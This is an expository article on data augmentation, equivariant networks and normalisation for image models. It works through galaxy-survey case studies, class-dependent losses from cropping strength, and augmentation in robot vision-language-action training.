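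Models can also fail at angles missing from the training data. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained models to predict how a simulated scene would change, using only part of the range of orientations. In two dimensions, an ordinary model's error was about 13 times as large at the worst unseen orientation as at the trained ones. An equivariant model's error was the same at every orientation, as the mathematics requires. Augmenting the ordinary model's training data with the full range of rotations reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. That is close enough for many purposes, but augmentation requires knowing the right transforms in advance and covering all of them. Wang also points out that a constant error need not be small. In three dimensions, the equivariant model's error was 0.43 at every angle,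 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

### Building the symmetry in

An equivariant network has the symmetry built in, so it doesn't have to learn it from examples. For quarter turns, the network applies every filter in four orientations and stores the four resulting maps in separate slots. Turning the picture by 90 degrees only turns each map and moves it to the next slot. The last layer can then combine the slots without regard to their order, which makes the answer invariant, or it can use the order as evidence.

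Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, compared these designs on nine image datasets, from aircraft to tissue slides. They started from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and trained each version from scratch. The table gives average accuracy on images in their usual orientation, relative to the ordinary network.

| Version | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
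| Ordinary network with random quarter turns in training | −7.7 points |
| Built-in quarter turns, orientation ignored at the end | +5.3 points |
| Built-in quarter turns, orientation kept | +10.3 points |

Augmentation lowered accuracy most where orientation is informative. On the aircraft pictures, it cut accuracy from 29.1% to 16.0%, while the equivariant network that kept orientation reached 57.0%. On tissue slides, where orientation means nothing, augmentation lowered accuracy by less than a point and the equivariant network raised it by less than two. The equivariant network's gain depended mainly on the number of training images and did not come from symmetry in the pictures as a whole. Hölzl and colleagues fitted a line that gives a gain of about 14 points for 10,000 images, 4 points for 100,000 and zero at about 267,000.

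The result reversed when both networks were first trained on ImageNet, with the equivariant one ending up 2.8 points behind. Built-in symmetry is therefore most attractive for someone with few images and no suitable pretrained model, as may happen with an unusual scientific instrument. Keeping orientation remained useful after pretraining. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when Hölzl and colleagues averaged out the orientation-specific weights in the last layer.

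These results come from tests on pictures in their usual orientation, so they don't show how well each network handles rotated ones. *GC-LIF* (2026) reports such a test on small images. Ordinary convolutional networks trained without rotations lost between 19 and 59 points on images rotated by quarter turns. Training with rotations recovered much of this loss, but equivariant networks trained without them still did better on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets.

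In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built quarter turns into Mamba, a newer type of network that reads a picture along fixed paths, and proved that the error is exactly zero for those turns. They also tried averaging an ordinary Mamba network's outputs over turned copies of the picture, but this performed worse than the built-in version. Averaging requires running the network once per copy, and the copies can't share information during those runs.

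A guarantee for quarter turns does not cover a 45-degree turn or a camera tilt of 10 degrees. Networks with more built-in angles come closer to covering these, but on a square grid they are only approximately equivariant at the angles in between. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested a robot controller built for eight directions. At tilts of up to 25 degrees, its average success rate was 43.7%, compared with 40.3% and 33.0% for two other models. 3D point clouds have no grid, so the symmetry can be exact. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) rotated point clouds in 10-degree steps about four kinds of axis, and networks with built-in invariance kept the same accuracy at every step.

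Another option is to correct the picture's orientation first and leave the network unchanged. Shin and colleagues put a small orientation detector in front of GPT-5.1. The detector found the right orientation for more than 99% of sideways pictures, and after correction the model scored 95.0% on multiple-choice questions about actions and interactions, against 95.4% on unrotated pictures. Telling the model that the picture was rotated made hardly any difference. Cleaning noisy pictures first worked less well, recovering most of the lost accuracy on one benchmark and none on another, because noise can't be reversed the way a quarter turn can.

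Straightening is less exact at other angles, because it can't restore the corners that left the frame. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports that the missing corner pixels can change the detector's estimate of the angle, so the final answer still varies with rotation even when the detector is an equivariant network.

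## A worked case: removing viewing conditions from galaxy images

Astronomers have tried both remedies on galaxy images, straightening each image beforehand and training on randomly rotated copies. The viewing conditions include the galaxy's angle, apparent size and position in the image, as well as the image's graininess. The position depends on where the survey's software centred the image, and the graininess is greater if the galaxy is faint or the exposure was short.

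### Why a network learns the viewing conditions first

Tohill and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to sort 30,488 Hubble Space Telescope images of distant galaxies into types without using labels. Many of these galaxies are clumpy or irregular and don't fit the classes that astronomers use for nearby ones. The team used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The first compresses each image into a few numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. A separate algorithm then groups galaxies with similar numbers.

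With so few numbers available, the network reduces its error most by encoding whatever changes the most light in the picture. Suppose a galaxy is a vertical bar of three pixels of brightness 8 through the middle of a dark three-by-three image. If the network rebuilds the bar horizontally, four pixels are wrong by 8 each, and the squared error is 256. If it gets the angle right but misses a faint clump that brightens two pixels by 2, the squared error is only 8. The network therefore encodes orientation, size and position before finer details, and the groups would partly reflect how the galaxies lie on the sky.

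To prevent this, Tohill and colleagues removed other objects from the background, rotated the galaxies to remove differences in orientation, rescaled them to a radius of 10 pixels and cropped away most of the empty sky. The network then represented each galaxy with three numbers, which captured its overall shape, its elongation and how concentrated its light was, with no sign of orientation. The grouping algorithm found four groups and left 9% of the galaxies ungrouped.

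The groups differed partly in elongation, which depends partly on the viewing angle. A thin round disk tilted by an angle $i$ looks like an ellipse whose short axis is $\cos i$ times its long axis. Its axis ratio is 1 when seen face-on and 0.5 when tilted by 60 degrees. Rotating the picture turns the ellipse but doesn't change this ratio, so the cleaning did not remove this effect of Earth's position.

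In a follow-up with the James Webb Space Telescope, *A Robust Study of High-Redshift Galaxies*, Tohill, Bamford and colleagues (2023) also dealt with the effect of distance on colour. Light from a galaxy at redshift $z$ arrives with its wavelength stretched by a factor of $1+z$. A filter centred on 1.5 micrometres records light that left the galaxy as green if $z=2$, but as ultraviolet if $z=7$. Young stars dominate the ultraviolet, so the same galaxy would look patchier at the higher redshift. For their 6,869 galaxies, the team used longer-wavelength filters at higher redshifts, from 1.5 micrometres for the nearest group to 4.4 for the farthest, so that every picture showed light emitted at roughly visible wavelengths. No transform of a picture taken through one filter could have done this, because the picture doesn't record the light at other wavelengths.

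### Normalisation is not augmentation

Tohill and colleagues call their cleaning, rotating and rescaling "augmentation", but these steps are better described as normalisation. Normalisation makes one fixed change to each picture, both in training and in use, so that the unwanted variation never reaches the network, whereas augmentation leaves the variation in and trains the network to ignore it. Normalisation requires measuring every galaxy, and those measurements can be wrong. For example, a nearly round galaxy has no clear long axis, and noise can spoil an estimate of a galaxy's radius. Augmentation needs no such measurements, but the invariance it produces is only approximate.

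The choice also depends on the network's task. A classifier gets the same label for every rotated copy, so training encourages it to ignore the angle. An ordinary autoencoder has to reproduce each copy at the angle shown, so random rotation does not encourage it to ignore orientation. Even so, *Minuet* (2025) reports that the compressed features of an autoencoder trained on randomly rotated galaxies did not record orientation. One explanation it offers is that the model had limited capacity and the galaxy's overall distribution of light dominated the training. Such networks therefore often encode orientation early, but not always.

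Researchers commonly apply random flips and quarter turns to labelled galaxy images. Together, these give eight versions of a square image without interpolation. *Mitigating variance shrinkage in multi-task galaxy property inference from imaging data* (2026) reports using both on 73,846 training galaxies.

### Giving one survey the noise of another

No program can remove noise exactly, so the practical way to match two surveys is to add noise to the cleaner one. Cavanagh, Bekki and Groves (2023) did this in *The redshift evolution of the S0 fraction for z < 1 in COSMOS* to find out how common lenticular galaxies, which have a disk but no spiral arms, were in the past. They had 14,034 labelled pictures of nearby galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which uses a telescope on the ground. They wanted to classify 85,378 noisier Hubble pictures from the COSMOS survey, mostly of much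 more distant galaxies.

Cavanagh and colleagues measured the background in batches of COSMOS pictures, then adjusted their settings until the altered SDSS pictures looked similar. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.3, on a scale where the brightest pixel is 1. The noise's mean was also random, between −0.02 and 0.1, to imitate different background levels. They took a network trained on clean SDSS pictures and continued training it on noisy ones at a tenth of the original learning rate. Results varied by about 10 points between runs, so they averaged the outputs of five networks.

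On moderately noisy SDSS pictures, the original network classified less than 30% correctly, while the retrained networks classified 70 to 80% correctly. The benefit varied by class. In the version with four classes, the retrained networks recognised 75% of lenticulars in noisy pictures, whereas the original had recognised 63% in clean ones. But they also misclassified up to 30% of spirals as lenticulars, probably because noise hides the arms that distinguish the two.

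Adding noise does not account for two other differences between the surveys, blurring and the wavelength at which the light was emitted. Cavanagh and colleagues argue that blurring by the telescope and the atmosphere matters little here, because after resizing it covers only about two pixels in either survey. The emitted wavelength depends on redshift. The COSMOS filter is centred near 0.81 micrometres, so it records light that a galaxy at redshift 0.1 emitted at 0.74 micrometres, but light that a galaxy at redshift 1 emitted at 0.41 micrometres. They limited this effect by excluding galaxies beyond redshift 1, but accept that both differences may have hurt performance.

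All these accuracies come from SDSS pictures with artificial noise, because the team had no labelled COSMOS pictures to test on. The COSMOS results suggest that the error rates were different there. Near redshift 1, the networks classified most galaxies as spirals and fewer than 1% as lenticular. If they had still been misclassifying close to 30% of spirals as lenticulars, the lenticular share would have been much higher. They also classified hardly any galaxies as elliptical, although Cavanagh and colleagues cite an earlier study implying that at least 15% of the galaxies in this field should be. This makes their main finding, a rise in lenticulars to about 40% by redshift 0.1, less certain than the SDSS accuracies suggest.

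### What a noisier exposure costs

Simulations can show the effect of noise alone, because a program can produce the same galaxy at two noise levels. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) made two versions of about 35,000 simulated pictures of spiral, elliptical and merging galaxies. One version imitated ten years of observations by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, and the other only one year. Ten times the exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2. The team trained a ResNet-18 using labels for the ten-year pictures only.

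| Training | Accuracy on ten-year pictures | Accuracy on one-year pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 43% |
| With domain adaptation | 82% | 66% |

The ordinary network classified most of the noisy galaxies as mergers. Domain adaptation is a family of methods for making a model work on a new domain, often without labels from it. The version used here adds a penalty to the loss when the network's internal summaries of the two sets of pictures are distributed differently. If $a_i$ are the summaries of the ten-year pictures and $b_i$ those of the one-year pictures, with $N$ of each, the penalty is

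$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[k(a_i,a_j)+k(b_i,b_j)-k(a_i,b_j)-k(b_i,a_j)\Big]$$

where $k(u,v)=e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2s^2}$ is close to 1 for similar summaries and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose each summary is a single number and $s=1$. If the ten-year pictures have summaries 0 and 1 and the one-year pictures have 3 and 4, the penalty is 1.08. If both sets have summaries 0 and 1, it is zero. Ćiprijanović and colleagues combined several values of $s$ and gave the penalty a weight of 0.05.

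The conditions favoured this method because both sets contained the same galaxies, and so the same mix of classes. The scores for mergers may also be somewhat too high. The team used flips and rotations to turn 2,542 mergers into 12,710 before splitting the pictures at random into training and test sets, so copies of the same merger could end up in both. They did not try adding matched noise to the ten-year pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether that simpler remedy would have worked as well. *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the same work, suggests combining augmentation with domain adaptation.

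Flips and rotations alone do little to correct this kind of shift. In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained on all eight flipped and rotated versions of 3,232 simulated galaxies and tested on 6,416 real SDSS galaxies. The real images differed in blurring, noise, background and the mix of galaxies. Domain adaptation raised accuracy from about 47% to 87% at the best point in training. Macro F1, which gives rare classes equal weight, rose from 30% to only 63%, and the team names the rare irregular galaxies as the next class to improve. They also warn that when the domains differ, forcing the model's summaries of them to match can pair spirals with ellipticals, so their best method concentrates on the summaries that match worst.

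### More data, less benefit

The training and test images in these experiments came from different sources. When both come from the same survey, the value of augmentation depends heavily on the number of training images. Butterworth and Spindler (2026) measured this in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*. They used Zoobot, a network that predicts how volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo classification project would answer ten questions about a galaxy's shape. The images came from DECaLS, a survey made with a telescope in Chile.

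They combined six augmentation settings with four training-set sizes, which gave 24 models. The full training set had about 180,000 galaxies, and the smaller ones had 50%, 25% and 10% as many. Every setting converted the images to greyscale and cropped them to 224 pixels across. Zoobot's usual crop is centred on a random point near the middle of the image, so even the setting called "None" probably included small shifts.

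| Setting | Random transforms besides the crop | Training time, 10% of the data | Training time, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Any rotation, zoom, slight stretch, horizontal flip | 56 min | 7 h 42 min |
| Rotation + Flip | Any rotation, horizontal flip | 45 min | 6 h 47 min |
| Rotation | Any rotation | 45 min | 5 h 22 min |
| Flips | Horizontal and vertical flips | 32 min | 4 h 44 min |
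| Zoom | Zoom, slight stretch | 30 min | 4 h 11 min |
| None | None | 13 min | 2 h 51 min |

"None" was the worst setting on almost every question at almost every training set size, and it usually trailed by the most with the smallest training set. On how tightly a galaxy's spiral arms are wound, the gap between settings was more than 10 percentage points with 10% of the data but only a few points with all of it. On some questions, "None" did as well as the other settings when trained on all the data.

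The theory predicts this when the images already show galaxies at every angle. If $W$ is the variance that comes from orientation, averaging over rotations reduces the variance of an average over $n$ galaxies by $W/n$. With ten times as many galaxies, the benefit is therefore a tenth as large.

Accuracy also levelled off on some questions as the training set grew. Doubling the data from 50% to 100% brought little or no improvement in judging whether a galaxy has spiral arms or how rounded it is, but counting spiral arms and recognising mergers still improved. Butterworth and Spindler also tested on galaxies where at least 80% of volunteers agreed on the answer. Accuracy was much higher there and levelled off on more questions. They conclude that a network of a given size has an accuracy limit that neither more data nor more augmentation can raise.

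None of the five other settings won overall. Each combination of setting and size had only one trained model, so small differences could be due to chance. On the question about roundness, however, the two settings with rotation but no stretching did better than the rest. The original setting stretches pictures by up to 10% but keeps the volunteers' answers, which probably makes some of those answers false.

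The longer training times came almost entirely from more passes through the data. A pass through the full set took just under seven minutes with the original setting and just over six and a half with "None". Training stopped after eight passes without improvement, for a total of about 67 passes with the original setting and 26 with "None". Butterworth and Spindler recommend the original setting for small training sets, and simpler transforms such as flips for large ones when computing time is short.

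The test galaxies came from the same survey as the training galaxies, with the same camera, image processing and question set. The study therefore measures how efficiently augmentation uses a collection of images, not robustness to a new telescope. None of the settings added noise. Adding it might be worthless on DECaLS but valuable on a noisier survey.

### Noise, shifts and rotations in search of faint streams

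Benitez-Walz, Mes and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive learning of extragalactic stellar streams*, combined all three kinds of transform to look for stellar streams, faint trails of stars that a large galaxy has pulled out of a smaller one. Few labelled examples exist, so they used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar summaries to two altered copies of the same picture and different summaries to different pictures. Their version replaces the first copy's summary with a close neighbour before making the comparison. Augmentation matters even more here than in a classifier, because without labels the transforms largely determine what the network learns to ignore.

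They trained on 38,334 galaxies from the Dark Energy Survey, in pictures 256 pixels across. For each copy, the program did the following in order:

1. It added between 10 and 50 fake stars outside the central galaxy.
2. It added Gaussian noise of between one and three times an estimate of the noise in each colour band.
3. With a probability of 30%, it shifted the picture by up to 32 pixels each way, then cropped and resized it.
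4. It flipped the picture horizontally and vertically, each with a probability of 50%.
5. It rotated the picture by any angle.
6. With a probability of 5%, it removed the colour.

The shifts are there because some galaxies were off-centre in their pictures. The fake stars have the same blurring as the real stars in each picture, since otherwise the network could learn to recognise the fakes. The noise is there because the background varied from one picture to another, and it makes a picture whose own noise equals the estimate between 1.4 and 3.2 times as noisy. Adding the noise before resizing and rotation isn't ideal, because any interpolation in those steps smooths it.

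*Comparison and verification methods to trace interaction-driven disturbances in galaxies* (2026) describes a similar procedure, with the same range of noise multipliers, shifts of up to 13 pixels, rotations of up to 72 degrees in either direction and size changes of up to 20%. The limit on rotation probably does little harm, since the galaxies already lie at all angles.

Benitez-Walz and colleagues' network grouped galaxies by how smooth they looked and signs of major mergers, but it did not separate galaxies with streams from those without. A classifier trained on the few labelled examples was also unreliable. The network also distinguished otherwise similar galaxies by their elongation, and the team point out that no augmentation can show a galaxy from another direction.

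Their preprocessing had also added a bias. To make faint streams visible, they used one of four contrast settings, depending on the galaxy's brightness. The network then grouped galaxies by contrast setting, an example of the acquisition shortcuts that *Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers* (2026) examines. Choosing the setting at random for 30% of the copies greatly weakened this grouping. They kept the percentage low because the settings might also help reveal streams.

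### When rotation is wrong

Rotation is safe for most galaxy pictures, but not when an object's direction relative to something outside it matters. Bjerkeli, Kainulainen and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *astromorph* to users of their software for comparing astronomical shapes. For example, the gravity of a nearby cluster slightly stretches the images of galaxies behind it, and astronomers use the direction of the stretch relative to the cluster as evidence. Rotating each galaxy's picture separately would destroy that evidence. If the label is the direction in which a spiral winds, a mirror flip makes the label wrong, because it turns clockwise into anticlockwise.

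Rotation can also create pictures that no telescope would take. If a telescope blurs more in one direction than in another, a rotated picture has its blur at the wrong angle. Even where rotation is appropriate, it may not remove orientation completely. Bjerkeli and colleagues trained a network with random rotations on about 2,900 maps of gas clouds in the Milky Way. They note that traces of orientation may remain in the network's summaries, and suggest that orientation may be correlated with other aspects of a cloud's shape. An equivariant network could guarantee invariance for the angles built into it.

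### Lost detail and biased labels

Distance removes detail that no augmentation can restore. Suppose a row of pixels across a galaxy with spiral arms has brightness values 0 8 0 8, and the same row across a smooth galaxy has 4 4 4 4. From far enough away, each pair of pixels averages into one, and both rows become 4 4. No rotation, shift or added noise can then show which galaxy had the arms. Augmentation can help only by degrading sharp pictures whose labels are known. A network trained on the degraded pictures can learn to use whatever evidence remains, and to give a less confident answer where there is none.

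The labels need to come from the sharp pictures, because volunteers make errors on blurred ones, and every augmented copy would repeat those errors. *Characterization of Residual Morphological Substructure Using Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges a related limit. Its training set contains 25,000 flipped and rotated pictures, 5,000 for each class, but the augmentation does not reduce the subjectivity of the original labels.

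Medina-Rosales and colleagues corrected the loss function instead of the pictures. Let $\alpha$ be a galaxy's apparent radius divided by the width of the telescope's blur. They assume that volunteers never call a smooth galaxy a disk, but call a disk smooth with probability

$$p(\text{labelled smooth}\mid\text{disk},\alpha)=e^{-\alpha^2/2\theta^2}$$

where they estimated $\theta$ as 11.25. Suppose the network gives a galaxy a probability of 0.8 of being a disk, but the volunteers called it smooth. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.2=1.61$, however blurred the picture. Under the new loss, if $\alpha=5$, volunteers would call a disk smooth 91% of the time, so the probability of the label "smooth" is $0.2+0.8\times0.91=0.92$ and the loss is only 0.08. If $\alpha=25$, the loss is 1.32, because volunteers would rarely miss such a well-resolved disk.

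The correction reduced the bias score to 0.287, from 0.378 for an ordinary network. Medina-Rosales and colleagues also found sharper Hubble pictures of 11 galaxies that the new network had relabeled from smooth to disk. Eight showed signs of spiral arms, and the other three were unclear.

To estimate $\theta$, they assumed that the true proportion of disks is the same at every resolution. This is reasonable if the galaxies at each resolution are otherwise similar, but it would be a poor assumption for a study like Cavanagh and colleagues', which asks whether the mix of galaxy types has changed over time. More distant galaxies are generally less well resolved, and we see them as they were longer ago, so the correction could remove a real change along with the volunteers' errors.

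## Setting the strength and checking which classes lose

Even a well-chosen transform can be too weak or too strong. Rotating photographs by 2 degrees adds hardly any variety to a training set, while rotating them by 60 degrees produces pictures that few photographers would take. A strong transform can also make the label wrong. For example, a crop that keeps only 8% of a picture of a car may show just a wheel. The best strength usually lies between these extremes and differs from class to class, so the setting with the best average accuracy can be bad for some classes.

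### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, put a number on each side of this trade-off. Affinity measures how unfamiliar the transformed pictures are to a model $m$ that has trained only on clean ones. It is the model's accuracy $A$ on transformed validation pictures minus its accuracy on the originals:

$$\text{affinity}=A(m,D'_{\text{val}})-A(m,D_{\text{val}})$$

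If a model trained on clean pictures gets 90% of the originals right and 70% of the transformed copies, the affinity is −20 points. Diversity is the average training loss at the end of training on the augmented pictures. A more varied set is harder to fit, so its final loss is higher. One clean model is enough to compute the affinity of every candidate transform, but diversity takes a full training run for each. After that run one could measure accuracy directly, so diversity is better for explaining a result than for choosing a setting.

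Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither measure predicted accuracy alone. At a given diversity, augmentations with higher affinity did better, and at a given affinity, more diversity generally helped. A transform with low affinity can still help. Rotating half the images by exactly 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, yet raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two points from a baseline of 89.7%.

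One series of experiments rotated training images by 60 degrees with a probability between 10% and 90%. Affinity fell linearly as the probability rose, which follows from its definition. If a model trained on unaugmented images classifies 90% of upright images and 30% of rotated ones correctly, rotating another 10% of the images lowers affinity by 6 percentage points. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability.

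The strength can also change during training. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that accuracy could rise quickly when they switched an augmentation off partway through and finished on clean pictures. Some transforms that had lowered accuracy when used throughout training now raised it above the baseline. But they tested on clean pictures from the same source as the training pictures. A team that adds noise to prepare for a noisier scanner might lose some of that protection by finishing on clean scans.

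### A bound with three terms

Bouyahia and colleagues describe the same trade-off with a bound on the generalisation gap, which here is the expected loss on new, untransformed images minus the training loss on augmented ones. Let $\mathcal D$ be the original distribution of images and $\mathcal D_{\text{aug}}$ the augmented one. The training set $S$ has $m$ images, $E$ is the set of $n$ random transforms applied to each, $W$ stands for the trained parameters, and $R$ limits how widely the loss can vary. Then

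$$|\text{gap}|\le R\left(\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal D\,\|\,\mathcal D_{\text{aug}})}+\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}I(S;W)}+\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb E\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}I_i(E;W)}\right)$$

The shift term, on the left, contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if augmentation leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as the transforms get stronger. The memorisation term, in the middle, contains the mutual information $I(S;W)$, which measures how much information the trained parameters contain about the training images. The sampling term, on the right, measures how much the parameters depend on which transforms the program drew for each image, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

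More diversity should reduce memorisation. A large shift term roughly corresponds to low affinity, but affinity reflects only changes that affect the model's answers. If a transform alters background that the model ignores, the divergence rises but affinity stays at zero.

Bouyahia and colleagues work out a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve with variance $s^2$ and augmentation adds noise with variance $t^2$. For data with one dimension, the shift term is

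$$R\sqrt{\rho-1-\ln\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}$$

With $s^2=1$, this is $0.07R$ for an added variance of 0.1, $0.44R$ for 1 and $1.22R$ for 10. As the added variance increases, the memorisation term shrinks and the sampling term grows towards an upper limit.

They also estimated the terms for small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, with rotations and shifts of increasing size. The shift term dominated and the other two stayed fairly flat, so the bound kept rising as the strength increased. The bound therefore explains the harm from strong augmentation better than the benefit of moderate augmentation, and minimising it would not have picked out a useful strength. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a small error, because a model can do equally badly on training and new images.

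### Which classes lose

Affinity, diversity and the bound are all averages over classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured accuracy for each class. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops, lowering the minimum crop size in steps from 100% of the picture's area to 8% and training 20 networks at each step. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

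The losses carried over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a simple classifier on top of them for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes. For one class, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the original training included random crops. Someone who downloads a pretrained model inherits such losses without choosing the augmentation.

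To check whether these results were due to chance, they tested, class by class, whether random crops had raised accuracy. At 99% confidence, they could reject an improvement for 2.6% of ImageNet classes, more than the roughly 1% that chance could produce. The figure was 0.0% for ConvNeXt and 0.7% for a vision transformer, both newer designs, so the evidence that cropping lowers accuracy for some classes is much weaker for them.

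Their explanation is that a crop that leaves the label correct for one class may make it wrong for another, and a network flexible enough to fit all its training pictures will fit the wrong labels too. However, they found similarly uneven effects from weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining a network that don't change the pictures. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the question to augmentations that combine two pictures into one.

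### Overlapping labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues show in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2023) that many of the losses are partly artefacts of the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label even if it shows several things. Another group had already relabelled the validation pictures and allowed more than one right answer. For the 50 classes that lost most under strong cropping, the average loss was 5 points with the original labels and 1 point with the new ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37 with the new labels, and none lost more than 11. The strongest cropping also gave the best accuracy on "barn spider" with the new labels.

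Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions behind the worst losses into four kinds:

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly identical classes | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

A network that switches from "sunglass" to "sunglasses" hasn't made a real mistake, but the other kinds of class confusion include real errors. For example, strong cropping can cut a picture labelled "academic gown" down to the mortarboard, and the network then learns to call a mortarboard a gown.

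The same mechanism explains why a network does worse on wheels when the program crops cars. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of wheels and 1,000 of cars, and a quarter of the car crops show only a wheel. Of the 1,250 pictures that now look like wheels, 250 have the label "car", so a network can at best give a wheel a probability of 0.8. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't change these numbers, so the remedy is to crop the cars less.

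Balestriero and colleagues had tried the opposite, removing augmentation from the classes that lost accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that wrongly absorbed pictures of other classes. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train networks at several strengths and count two kinds of error for each class: pictures of other classes that the network puts into it (false positives) and pictures of its own that the network misses (false negatives).
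2. Pick the classes whose false positives grew most under strong cropping.
3. Give each of those classes the strength with the fewest errors of both kinds together, and keep strong cropping for the rest.

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Milder for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
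| Adjusted for 50 absorbing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjustment recovered almost half of the accuracy that the affected classes had lost to strong cropping, while average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. On a small vision transformer, adjusting just ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the team seems to have set the strengths and measured the results on the same validation images.

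Some classes still lose several points with the better labels, so overlap between classes doesn't explain all of the losses. Weight decay also has similar effects, even though it doesn't change what an image shows. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that uneven accuracy is a general result of maximising an average. Their method, CLAM, gives more weight in training to classes with low accuracy. It builds on a standard rule that multiplies each class's weight by $e^{-\tau v}$, where $v$ is the class's accuracy and $\tau$ sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With $\tau=1$, two equally weighted classes with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 get new weights of 0.40 and 0.60.

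Putting all the weight on the worst class made training swing back and forth between classes, so CLAM gives every class a minimum weight. On six datasets, CLAM made accuracy more even across classes with little effect on the average. But it can't correct a false label. If a cropped car looks like a wheel, putting more weight on wheels will make the network mistake more cars for wheels.

### The same pattern on smaller pictures

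Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured strength as the share cut from both the height and the width, so a strength of 36% leaves 41% of the area. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 76.4% with a strength of 10%, then fell steeply and levelled off at about 21% from a strength of 70%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% with a strength of 36%. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% at a strength of only 10%, and was near zero by 43%.

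The fall was steeper than on ImageNet, probably partly because all the training pictures in a run had the same crop size. At high strengths, the network never saw a whole garment. The usual ImageNet crop varies from the chosen minimum up to the full picture.

They also compared network designs on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy on dresses began to fall rapidly at a cropping strength of 40% for ResNet-50, 30% for EfficientNetV2S and 47% for a Swin transformer. The transformer tolerated stronger cropping, but its best average accuracy was slightly lower than ResNet-50's. A strength that suits one network may therefore be too high for another, even on the same pictures.

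### Type, combination and placement in robot training

The right strength for an augmentation also depends on which others are used with it. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) tested this on π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, two vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained the models further by trial and error on simulated tabletop tasks, then tested them on 1,662 tasks with altered textures, lighting, layout, camera position or sensor noise.

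One augmentation shifted the picture by up to 10 of its 224 pixels. The other, an overlay, blended the camera picture with a random photograph in equal parts. The table gives the average success rate over the five kinds of change and the separate rates for two of them.

| Augmentation | π0.5: average | Camera | Noise | GR00T: average | Camera | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 45.7% | 40.7% | 66.0% | 39.4% | 50.4% |
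| Shifts | 78.9% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 76.0% | 58.8% | 58.4% |
| Overlays | 81.7% | 55.1% | 67.8% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 59.3% |
| Both | 75.9% | 48.4% | 49.3% | 69.0% | 42.3% | 55.8% |

Shifts helped most when the camera had moved, and overlays helped most against sensor noise. π0.5 had been weakest on noise and gained more from overlays, while GR00T had been weakest on camera position and gained more from shifts. Grooten and Vanschoren recommend choosing the transform that resembles the change the model handles worst. Using both transforms was worse than using the better one alone, probably because together they altered the picture too much. The photograph's share in the overlay mattered less. On π0.5, every share from 10% to 90% beat no augmentation, and 50% was best.

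Which part of the system received the altered pictures mattered far more. This kind of training uses an actor, which chooses movements, and a critic, which estimates from the picture how well the task is going. All the results in the table come from altering only the critic's pictures. When the actor received overlays too, π0.5's average success rate fell to 0.1%.

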